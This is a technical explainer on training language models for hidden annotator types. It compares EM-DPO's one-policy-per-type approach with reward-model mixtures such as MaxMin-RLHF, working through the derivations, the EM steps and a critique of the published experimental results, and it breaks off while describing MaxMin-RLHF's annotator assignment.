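# One policy per annotator type (EM-DPO) versus a mixture of reward models followed by reinforcement learning

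## Hidden annotator types and the two ways to train for them

Developers tune language models on thousands of human comparisons. In each one, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single scoring function, the reward, to all the comparisons and then trains the model to write answers that score well. This works when annotators broadly agree on what a good answer is, but often they disagree, and nobody has recorded which kind of annotator gave which label.

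Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, simulated a population in which 80% of annotators prefer upbeat film reviews and 20% prefer short ones. They fitted one reward model to the pooled comparisons and trained GPT-2, a small language model, against it. GPT-2 then wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. In a larger experiment, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators, they measured how well a single reward model predicts each group's choices. With two groups of equal size, its accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing.

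Both approaches assume that the population contains K hidden annotator types and that annotators of the same type share one reward function. The policy-mixture approach trains one language model per type and infers the types from the probabilities those models assign to the answers. Its main example is EM-DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024). The reward-mixture approach, which MaxMin-RLHF uses, fits K reward functions to the comparisons and then optimizes one or more language models against them by reinforcement learning.

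### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

Both routes need a rule that connects an annotator's choices with the value the annotator places on each answer. Both use the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal statement in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator chooses $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

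$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a margin of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a margin of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Annotators in this model make fewer mistakes when the margin is larger.

Annotators always compare answers to the same prompt, and their choices depend on the difference between the answers' rewards. These choices therefore determine the reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. For example, if every review of a certain film scored ten points higher, no comparison between two reviews of that film would change.

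To estimate the reward, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to maximize the probability of the observed choices. This means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ over the data set, which is the standard loss for binary classification.

### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

A reward does not yet write reviews. For that the developer needs a policy, which is a language model seen as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives every possible answer a probability. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and looks for the policy that maximizes

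$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can end up generating only a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

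This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

To prove this, we divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns maximization into minimization, and write out the KL term. This gives the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. We then move the reward inside the logarithm as $\exp(r/\beta)$, and multiply and divide by $Z(x)$ to normalize the denominator into the distribution $\pi^*$. The expression becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

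The best policy therefore reweights the reference policy. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

The formula is impractical for generating text directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. RLHF therefore approximates the optimum. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

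### Reading the reward off the policy

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the trained policy makes the answer than the reference policy does. The second term contains the sum nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share that prompt, so in the margin the term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

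$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Substituting this margin into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the probability of each human choice a function of the policy. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the same classification loss as before and no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is its implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly.

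In principle, DPO loses nothing compared with fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. They also proved that for any reward, some policy has an implicit reward that matches it up to such a term, as long as the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability. DPO cannot recover the absolute level of the reward, but neither can a reward model fitted to comparisons.

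### What changes with K types

All of this assumed one reward function. If the annotators belong to several types, the pooled data no longer follow a Bradley-Terry model, even when each type does so exactly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and the film reviews can illustrate it. Suppose there are three reviews, one long and upbeat, one long and flat, and one short and flat. The 80% majority gives the upbeat review a reward of 4 and the others 0, while the minority gives the short review 4 and the others 0. In the pooled data, the upbeat review beats the long flat one 89% of the time, and the long flat one beats the short one 40% of the time. A single reward function that reproduces both figures implies that the upbeat review beats the short one 84% of the time, but the true figure is 79%.

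Shirali and colleagues showed that when a developer runs plain DPO on such data, and has enough of it, the policy's implicit reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. In their example, three equally common types of annotator judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Averaged over the types, long and short summaries earn more reward than medium ones, yet DPO ranks medium first. The ranking can also flip when the developer changes how often each alternative appears in the data set, and collecting more data does not fix this.

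The remedy is to write the types into the likelihood. Let $\eta_k$ be the share of type $k$ in the population and $r_k$ its reward function. Annotator $i$ makes $m_i$ comparisons, and in the $j$-th of them prefers $y^w_{ij}$ to $y^l_{ij}$ on prompt $x_{ij}$. The probability of all the recorded choices is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^l_{ij})\big).$$

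The sum over types is outside the product over an annotator's comparisons, so each annotator has the same type for all of their comparisons. If the sum were inside the product, each comparison would draw a new type, and knowing that two labels came from the same person would be useless. The developer therefore needs an annotator identifier on every comparison, but no information about what kind of person the annotator is. The formula also assumes that the prompts an annotator sees don't depend on their type, which holds if the developer assigns prompts at random.

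We can infer an annotator's type from their repeated choices. Suppose an annotator picks a shorter, gloomier review over a longer, happier one. The upbeat type makes such a choice with probability 0.3, and the brevity type with probability 0.7. If 80% of annotators are the upbeat type and 20% are the brevity type, Bayes' rule gives a 37% probability that this annotator is the brevity type. After five such choices, the probability is 95%. This posterior probability is the annotator's responsibility for the type, written $\gamma_{ik}$.

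Chidambaram and colleagues concede that annotators' preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend using K discrete groups as a standard approximation in psychometrics and economics that is easier to interpret and to fit with limited data.

### Expectation-maximization

Maximizing this likelihood directly is awkward because both the types and the reward functions are unknown. If the developer knew the types, they could sort the comparisons into K groups by type and fit one model to each, and if they knew the reward functions, they could infer the types with Bayes' rule.

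*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes expectation-maximization (EM) as an iterative way to find maximum likelihood estimates in models with hidden variables. EM starts from a guess at the K models and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes each annotator's responsibilities, which are the probabilities that the annotator belongs to each type. The maximization step refits each model on all the comparisons, weighted by those responsibilities, and re-estimates the type shares. The steps repeat until the estimates change little. Some versions skip the weights and assign each annotator wholly to the best-fitting type.

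*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) states the usual guarantee that the likelihood rises at every round and EM converges to a local optimum. That optimum may be poor, and Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point and can stall at a saddle point. The guarantee is also weaker for large networks, because a limited number of gradient steps only approximates the refitting the theory requires.

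Before using EM, the developer has to decide what is hidden. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* uses EM to infer which answer is truly better and how reliable each annotator is, so it treats disagreement as error. In the film review example, that model would tend to mark the annotators who like brevity as unreliable, whereas the K-type likelihood treats them as consistent judges with a different taste.

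### The two routes, step by step

The policy-mixture route runs as follows.

1. Start from K policies, each initialized from the reference policy or a fine-tuned variant of it, and a guess at the type shares.
2. For every comparison, compute the margin under each policy from its log-ratios, and combine an annotator's margins into responsibilities.
3. Train each policy with the DPO loss, weighting every comparison by the annotator's responsibility for that type, and update the type shares.
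4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responsibilities settle.
5. Keep the K policies, or merge them into one.

The reward-mixture route has the same loop, with a different object inside it.

1. Start from K reward models.
2. For every comparison, compute the margin under each reward model, and use an annotator's margins to infer the type.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now attached to it.
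4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the memberships settle.
5. Optimize a policy against the K rewards by reinforcement learning, or optimize one policy against each.

In the policy-mixture route, the language models are finished when the loop ends, and no model has to generate text during training. The reward-mixture loop produces K scoring functions but no new language model, and all of that route's text generation happens in step 5.

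### Two separate choices

Training for hidden annotator types involves two separate decisions. One is whether the reward is implicit in a policy or explicit in a separate model, and the other is whether users end up with K policies or one. The usual comparison, between EM-DPO's K policies and MaxMin-RLHF's single policy, mixes up these decisions. Researchers have built all four combinations.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows most plainly that the choice between one policy and several is independent of whether rewards are explicit, because it uses explicit rewards for both. Park, Liu and colleagues learn a reward model for each annotator or cluster of annotators and use these models for personalized policies. They also combine individual reward models by rules from social choice theory and train a single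 policy on the result. Chidambaram and colleagues, who use implicit rewards, merge their K policies into one by limiting the worst regret of any type, where a type's regret is the reward it loses compared with the policy trained for it.

| | K policies | One policy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | EM-DPO, one policy per type (Chidambaram and colleagues) | EM-DPO followed by a min-max regret merger (Chidambaram and colleagues) |
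| Explicit reward | Personalized policies from several reward models (Park and colleagues) | MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues); a policy trained on an aggregated reward (Park and colleagues) |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, likens EM-style direct alignment to a move from a single-winner election to a multi-winner or personalized system. The comparison fits the left-hand column of the table, whichever kind of reward produced the policies, but not the merged version of EM-DPO, which produces a single policy.

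The choice between K policies and one depends largely on how the model will be used. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy is essential when the developer cannot observe a user's type at the time of use, and may be preferable anyway where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Whether to keep the reward implicit is a more technical choice that depends on accuracy, computation and what the developer wants to do with the types afterwards. Researchers who change both in the same experiment cannot tell which change made the difference.

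The two methods appeared three months apart. Chakraborty and colleagues posted MaxMin-RLHF in February 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. Chidambaram and colleagues posted EM-DPO in May 2024, arguing that RLHF with many reward models becomes resource-intensive and that DPO offers a more stable pipeline. Their October 2025 revision added an analysis of when comparisons can identify the annotator types. The paper was published at AISTATS in May 2026 with a new subtitle, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*.

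## How EM-DPO infers types from policy log-ratios

EM-DPO gets its evidence about annotator types from the K policies themselves. If one policy has raised the probability of the answers an annotator chose relative to those the annotator rejected, while another has lowered it, the annotator more likely belongs to the first policy's type.

### The expectation step

Annotator $i$ made $m_i$ comparisons. Let $\Delta_{ijk}$ be the margin of the $j$-th comparison under policy $k$:

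$$\Delta_{ijk} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y^w_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_{ij} \mid x_{ij})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y^l_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}.$$

If the annotator belongs to type $k$, and policy $k$ is optimal for that type, the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(\Delta_{ijk})$. The model treats an annotator's choices as independent once the type is fixed, so these probabilities multiply. The annotator's record also contains the prompts, and each prompt has some probability $p(x_{ij} \mid k)$ of reaching an annotator of type $k$. Bayes' rule then gives the responsibility

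$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{ijk})\, p(x_{ij} \mid k)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{ij\ell})\, p(x_{ij} \mid \ell)}.$$

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are unrelated to type, so that $p(x_{ij} \mid k)$ has the same value $\rho(x_{ij})$ for every $k$. The product of the $\rho(x_{ij})$ is then a common factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator, and it cancels:

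$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{ijk})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{ij\ell})}.$$

The assumption fails on a platform where annotators pick their own topics. If type A is twice as likely as type B to receive a certain prompt, seeing that prompt in an annotator's record should double the odds that the annotator is type A. Five such prompts should multiply the odds by 32, but the simplified formula omits this factor.

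With two types, the formula is easier to read as log-odds:

$$\log \frac{\gamma_{iA}}{\gamma_{iB}} = \log \frac{\eta_A}{\eta_B} + \sum_{j} \log \frac{\sigma(\Delta_{ijA})}{\sigma(\Delta_{ijB})}.$$

Each comparison adds one term to the sum. The term is zero when both policies predict the comparison equally well, however confident they are, so only comparisons that they predict with different probabilities help identify the type.

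### Beta and the certainty of the responsibilities

Suppose there are two types with equal shares, and an annotator has made four comparisons. For each policy, the table gives the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and the resulting probability of the choice when $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Comparison | Log-ratio difference, A | Log-ratio difference, B | Probability, A | Probability, B |
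|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | −3 | 0.646 | 0.426 |
| 2 | +4 | +1 | 0.599 | 0.525 |
| 3 | −2 | +2 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 4 | +8 | −5 | 0.690 | 0.378 |
| Product | | | 0.120 | 0.046 |

The responsibility of type A is 0.120 / (0.120 + 0.046), or about 0.72. Responsibility also depends on the type shares, so if type A made up only 20% of the population, the same four choices would give it a responsibility of 0.39.

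Without $\beta$, the margins are the raw differences, +6 instead of +0.6 and so on. The product is then 0.117 for A and 0.0002 for B. The responsibility of type A rises to about 0.998, which makes the moderate evidence from the four choices look almost conclusive.

The derivation requires $\beta$, because the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Chidambaram and colleagues omit it from the pseudocode for EM-DPO (Algorithm 1 in their October 2025 revision). Their appendix includes it, as did the main text of the 2024 version, and their list of settings sets it to 0.1. The omission is probably a typo, but anyone implementing the method from the pseudocode should know what $\beta$ does.

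The pseudocode, read literally, sets $\beta$ to 1 in both steps, which is different but consistent. With exact optimization, the differences in log-ratio are inversely proportional to $\beta$, so multiplying them by $\beta$ gives the same responsibilities for any $\beta$. A developer who mixes the two conventions, training the policies with $\beta = 0.1$ but computing responsibilities without it, makes every margin ten times too large. Each annotator is then assigned almost entirely to one type after a handful of choices. EM also loses its guarantee, because the two steps no longer improve the same likelihood.

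People can differ in what they prefer and in how strongly they prefer it. *MixDPO* (2026) treats $\beta$ as the strength of preference and learns a probability distribution over it instead of a set of types. In experiments with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-1B, the learned distribution was narrower on Anthropic's HH data set than on PRISM and Community Alignment. EM-DPO has one fixed $\beta$, so it can represent differences in strength only through the types. Two groups that rank answers identically but differ in how consistently they choose have different reward functions, so they could take up two of the K types.

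### The maximization step

The maximization step maximizes the expected log-likelihood, with the responsibilities standing in for the unknown types:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{ik} \Big[ \log \eta_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ijk}) \Big].$$

The type shares appear only in the $\log \eta_k$ term and the policies only in the other, so the developer can update them separately. For the shares, let $w_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$ be the total responsibility of type $k$. The task is to maximize $\sum_k w_k \log \eta_k$ with the shares adding up to 1. At the maximum, $w_k / \eta_k$ takes the same value for every type, so the shares are proportional to the totals. Each annotator's responsibilities add up to 1, so the totals add up to $n$, and

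$$\eta_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik}.$$

The new share of a type is its average responsibility.

For the policies, maximizing $Q$ means minimizing

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ijk})$$

for each $k$. This is the DPO loss with every comparison weighted by its annotator's responsibility for type $k$. If the policies are separate networks, the step amounts to K independent runs of weighted DPO. If they share some parameters, the developer has to train them together.

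A gradient step on one comparison moves policy $k$ in the direction

$$\beta\, \gamma_{ik}\, \sigma(-\Delta_{ijk}) \big[ \nabla \log \pi_k(y^w_{ij} \mid x_{ij}) - \nabla \log \pi_k(y^l_{ij} \mid x_{ij}) \big].$$

As in plain DPO, the step is larger when the policy predicts the choice poorly, but in EM-DPO it also scales with the responsibility. In the worked example, all four comparisons train policy A with weight 0.72 and policy B with weight 0.28. Policy A ranks the third comparison incorrectly and the fourth correctly by a wide margin, so $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.55 for the third and 0.31 for the fourth.

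Each annotator counts once in the update to the type shares, but in the policy loss an annotator with 100 comparisons counts ten times as much as one with 10. A few prolific annotators can therefore dominate a type's policy without increasing its estimated share.

### Three or more answers

Annotators sometimes pick the best of several answers. Let $Y_r$ be the set of rejected answers, and write $\hat r_k(y)$ for the implicit reward of answer $y$ under policy $k$. EM-DPO then replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

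$$P_k(y_w \succ Y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r_k(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r_k(y_w)} + \sum_{y \in Y_r} e^{\hat r_k(y)}}.$$

With a single rejected answer, this is again the sigmoid of the margin. The term that depends only on the prompt still cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +6 and the two rejected answers have log-ratios of +2 and −4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of this choice is 49%, compared with 33% under the reference policy, where all the log-ratios are zero.

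Both EM steps stay the same except that $P_k$ replaces $\sigma(\Delta_{ijk})$. The formula uses only the annotator's top choice, so annotators do not have to rank the rejected answers.

### Why identical policies never separate

In the October 2025 pseudocode, EM-DPO starts from K copies of the reference policy and equal type shares. If implemented literally, this initialization cannot separate the types. Every log-ratio is zero, so every margin is zero and each policy gives every choice a probability of one half. The product over an annotator's $m_i$ comparisons is therefore $2^{-m_i}$ for all types, and each responsibility equals $1/K$.

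The maximization step doesn't separate the policies. The new shares are again $1/K$, and all K policies minimize the same loss from the same starting point. If they are trained on the data in the same order, they get the same updates and stay identical in every later round. The result is K copies of the policy that plain DPO would have produced. Unequal starting shares don't change this if each refit is exact, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which policy minimizes it.

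The policies therefore have to differ at the start, and EM tends to widen the difference. For example, if policy A slightly favors short answers, annotators who chose short answers get a slightly higher responsibility for type A, and policy A then trains more on their choices.

Chidambaram and colleagues create the initial difference with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points into clusters around K centers. In their K-means baseline, each user's point is the average embedding of the texts the user preferred, computed with the language model RoBERTa-Large. This average reflects what the preferred texts are about and leaves out the rejected ones. Users with similar tastes could therefore land in different clusters if they were shown different topics. Chidambaram and colleagues also suggest starting from annotator demographics or a language model's guess at the type.

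Random differences can also break the symmetry between models. In a toy experiment with two annotators, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) started from two copies of a pretrained model and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The mixture recovered both annotators' preference distributions, although the data had no annotator identifiers. Park and colleagues' clustering method, which also trains its policies with DPO, starts by assigning each user to a cluster at random. With many users per cluster, the random groups are similar, so the early rounds can only build on chance differences between them.

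The flat start is harmless when there is only one policy. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also combines EM with DPO log-ratios, but its hidden variable is whether a label is correct, and it estimates a reliability for each annotator. At the start of training, the policy gives each answer a probability near one half of being preferred, so the posterior probability that a label is correct is about equal to the annotator's estimated reliability. As long as that estimate starts above one half, training still pushes the policy toward the recorded choice.

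### Soft and hard assignment

EM-DPO lets an annotator belong partly to several types. Hard assignment instead gives all of an annotator's comparisons to the policy that predicts them best. Park and colleagues do this by maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log P_k(\text{choice}_{ij}).$$

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the same rule in a baseline with linear reward functions, assigning each user to the cluster with the lowest total loss.

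This objective contains no type shares, so hard assignment ignores how rare a type is. In the earlier example of the annotator with four comparisons, if type A again makes up 20% of the population, soft assignment gives A a responsibility of 0.39 and leans toward B. Hard assignment gives the annotator entirely to A, because A predicts the choices better. Hard assignment also tends to exaggerate the differences between types, since it assigns every annotator of uncertain type wholly to whichever policy fits slightly better.

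Chidambaram and colleagues argue that soft assignment has stronger theoretical guarantees, because its steps improve the likelihood of the mixture, while those of hard assignment improve the likelihood under the single best assignment. In practice, the two methods can assign an annotator almost identically. If the annotator repeated the same pattern of choices eight times, making 32 comparisons, the odds in favor of A would be about 2,000 to 1 with equal shares, and the soft weights would be 0.9995 and 0.0005. The choice between the methods matters mostly for annotators with few comparisons and in early rounds, when the policies still resemble each other.

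### One type per annotator or one per comparison

EM-DPO assumes that an annotator has the same type in every comparison. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, instead draw a new hidden variable for each comparison. Their model calls the K policies experts, and gives a choice the probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x, y_w) - r_k(x, y_l)\big),$$

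where $w_k(x)$ is the weight of expert $k$ on prompt $x$. An expert's responsibility for a comparison is its term in this sum divided by the whole sum.

With equal weights, the four comparisons in the worked example would give expert A responsibilities of 0.60, 0.53, 0.45 and 0.65. EM-DPO multiplies the evidence from all four and gives expert A a single responsibility of 0.72 for the annotator. The per-comparison model keeps the four responsibilities separate, so the third comparison trains expert B more than expert A. The per-comparison model suits a data set without annotator identifiers, or one in which the same person wants different things from different tasks. If annotators' tastes are stable, it discards the best evidence of them, which is knowing which comparisons came from the same person. The two models are the same when each annotator makes only one comparison, as in Chidambaram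 and colleagues' experiment with personality items.

Bohne and colleagues train the mixture on small batches. For each batch, they compute the responsibilities, use them to weight a DPO-style loss that updates every expert, recompute the experts' implicit rewards, and update the weights $w_k$. The two variants differ in how they update these weights. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt and sets them to the average responsibilities. MoE-DPO trains a gating network, a small classifier that predicts the responsibilities from the prompt and, optionally, user information. The experts can be separate models or separate output heads on one shared model.

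Bohne and colleagues' loss also differs from EM-DPO's because they define one reward for the whole mixture, $\log \sum_k w_k e^{r_k}$, and train every expert to maximize it under the expert's own KL penalty. If the experts share a reference policy, this objective has the same optimum for all of them, so any specialization must come from the weighted fit to the comparisons.

The Mix-DPO experiments used movie reviews written by GPT-2. Automatic scoring functions labeled pairs of reviews by positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar, and Mix-DPO used three experts to separate these preferences. The trained models then completed 10,000 test prompts, and the same functions scored the completions.

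| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO policy | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Three heads, combined | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Head 0 alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Three heads, weights fixed at 1/3 | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Three separate models, combined | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.232 |

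The main text gives the separate models a combined grammar score of 0.465, while the appendix gives 0.232. The appendix figure is more plausible, because the three models score between 0.198 and 0.243 individually.

The heads differ, with head 1 producing the most positive reviews and head 2 the best grammar. Combining them beats single DPO on sentiment and grammar, but the combination scores lower on informativeness than single DPO and each individual head. Learning the weights improves results little over fixing each at one third.

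The evidence that the method discovered the three kinds of label is weak. Averaged over the comparisons of the matching kind, the heads' responsibilities moved from 0.33 to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Bohne and colleagues describe this as a clear separation, but a head that had specialized in its own kind of comparison would have a responsibility near 1. One would expect small changes when the method has to infer the expert for each comparison from that comparison alone.

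The MoE-DPO experiment added 25,000 pairs of Amazon book reviews to 25,000 pairs of movie reviews, and used a gating network that started with about 65% accuracy at telling the two apart. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 with single DPO to 0.639 on movies, and from 0.648 to 0.734 on books. With the gating network frozen, the scores were 0.638 and 0.709. The gain is real but provides little evidence about hidden annotators, because the prompt largely reveals whether the review concerns a book or a movie, and the same sentiment function scores both. MoE-DPO uses this link between prompt and type, which EM-DPO assumes does not exist.

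### The GlobalOpinionQA test

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated users from four countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, which contains the distribution of answers to opinion polls in each country. They drew 15% of users from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan, with 1,500 users for training and 400 for testing. Each user answered 32 questions, which gives 48,000 training comparisons. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question. Eight of the resulting eleven wordings went into training, and the other three into validation and testing. The test therefore measures whether the policies generalize to new wordings of the training questions.

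For each question, the simulation draws a user's answer from the country's distribution and marks another option, picked at random, as rejected. In Mexico, for example, 84% support using the army against drug traffickers, 13% oppose it and 3% don't answer. When the pair is support and opposition, a Mexican user therefore picks support 87% of the time. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its popularity, so the data fit EM-DPO's model of choice very well. They fit its assumption about prompts less well, because the pair of options depends on the user's country even though the question does not. The chosen answer is always in the pair, so answers that are popular in a country appear more often in its users' pairs. The expectation step doesn't use this information.

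The authors fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, with $K = 4$, $\beta = 0.1$ and five rounds of EM. They compared the result with one DPO policy per K-means cluster, one DPO policy per true country, and a single DPO policy for everyone. Each cell below gives the average margin on the country's test comparisons, followed by the accuracy, which in DPO experiments normally means the share of comparisons with a positive margin.

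| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 0.853 / 71.0% | 1.474 / 71.5% | 1.558 / 74.7% | 1.617 / 76.7% |
| K-means clusters | 0.750 / 70.2% | 1.228 / 71.8% | 1.307 / 74.7% | 1.163 / 76.5% |
| True countries | 0.733 / 70.3% | 1.302 / 74.0% | 1.233 / 73.8% | 1.183 / 77.9% |
| Single DPO | 0.613 / 68.1% | 1.139 / 73.2% | 1.187 / 75.4% | 1.187 / 75.4% |

EM-DPO has the largest margins in all four countries, but its accuracy, averaged over the countries, is close to that of the alternatives. It scores 73.5%, against 73.3% for K-means, 74.0% for the true countries and 73.0% for single DPO. Single DPO is more accurate than EM-DPO for Indonesia and Mexico. EM-DPO's clearest gain over single DPO is 2.9 percentage points for Britain, the smallest group, where a single policy should do worst.

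Accuracy is a safer measure than the average margin, because the scale of the margins can differ between policies. Doubling all of a policy's log-ratios doubles its average margin without changing which answer it ranks higher in any pair. Longer training on the same comparisons often has a similar effect, and EM-DPO trains over five rounds. The average log-probability of the test choices would also be fairer than the average margin, since it penalizes confident errors.

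The scale problem also affects the comparison with policies trained on users' true countries. EM-DPO's margins are larger than theirs, but a difference in scale is a simpler explanation for this than better grouping of users, especially as the policies trained on the true countries are more accurate for Indonesia and Pakistan. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found hidden structure within the labeled groups. However, the simulation gives all users in a country the same answer distribution, so there are no subgroups within a country to find. EM-DPO could still gain by pooling users from countries that answer alike.

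The metric also favors methods with more policies, because the authors report, for each country, the policy with the highest average margin on that country's evaluation data. EM-DPO has four candidates per country, the K-means baseline has two (one per cluster), and single DPO has one. The K-means baseline's disadvantage against EM-DPO may therefore come from having fewer policies as much as from how it groups users. The authors also used these margins to choose $K = 4$. The margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, while accuracy showed no trend.

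Picking the best policy for each country shows that the set contains a suitable one, but a deployed system would have to find it without knowing the country. The simulation records every user's country, so one could test the expectation step directly by checking whether users from the same country receive high responsibilities for the same type.

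## Fitting K reward functions and optimizing a policy against them

The reward-mixture approach infers annotator types with the same Bayesian inference as EM-DPO, but its evidence comes from K reward models. Language model training starts only after those reward models are finished.

### Assigning annotators to reward models

Chakraborty and colleagues begin MaxMin-RLHF with K pretrained reward models and repeat two steps. They first assign each annotator $i$ to the reward model that gives the annotator's recorded choices the highest probability:

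$$k(i) = \arg\max_{k} \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^l_{ij})\big).$$

They then refit each reward model on the comparisons of its own annotators, using the ordinary classification loss, and continue until the procedure converges.

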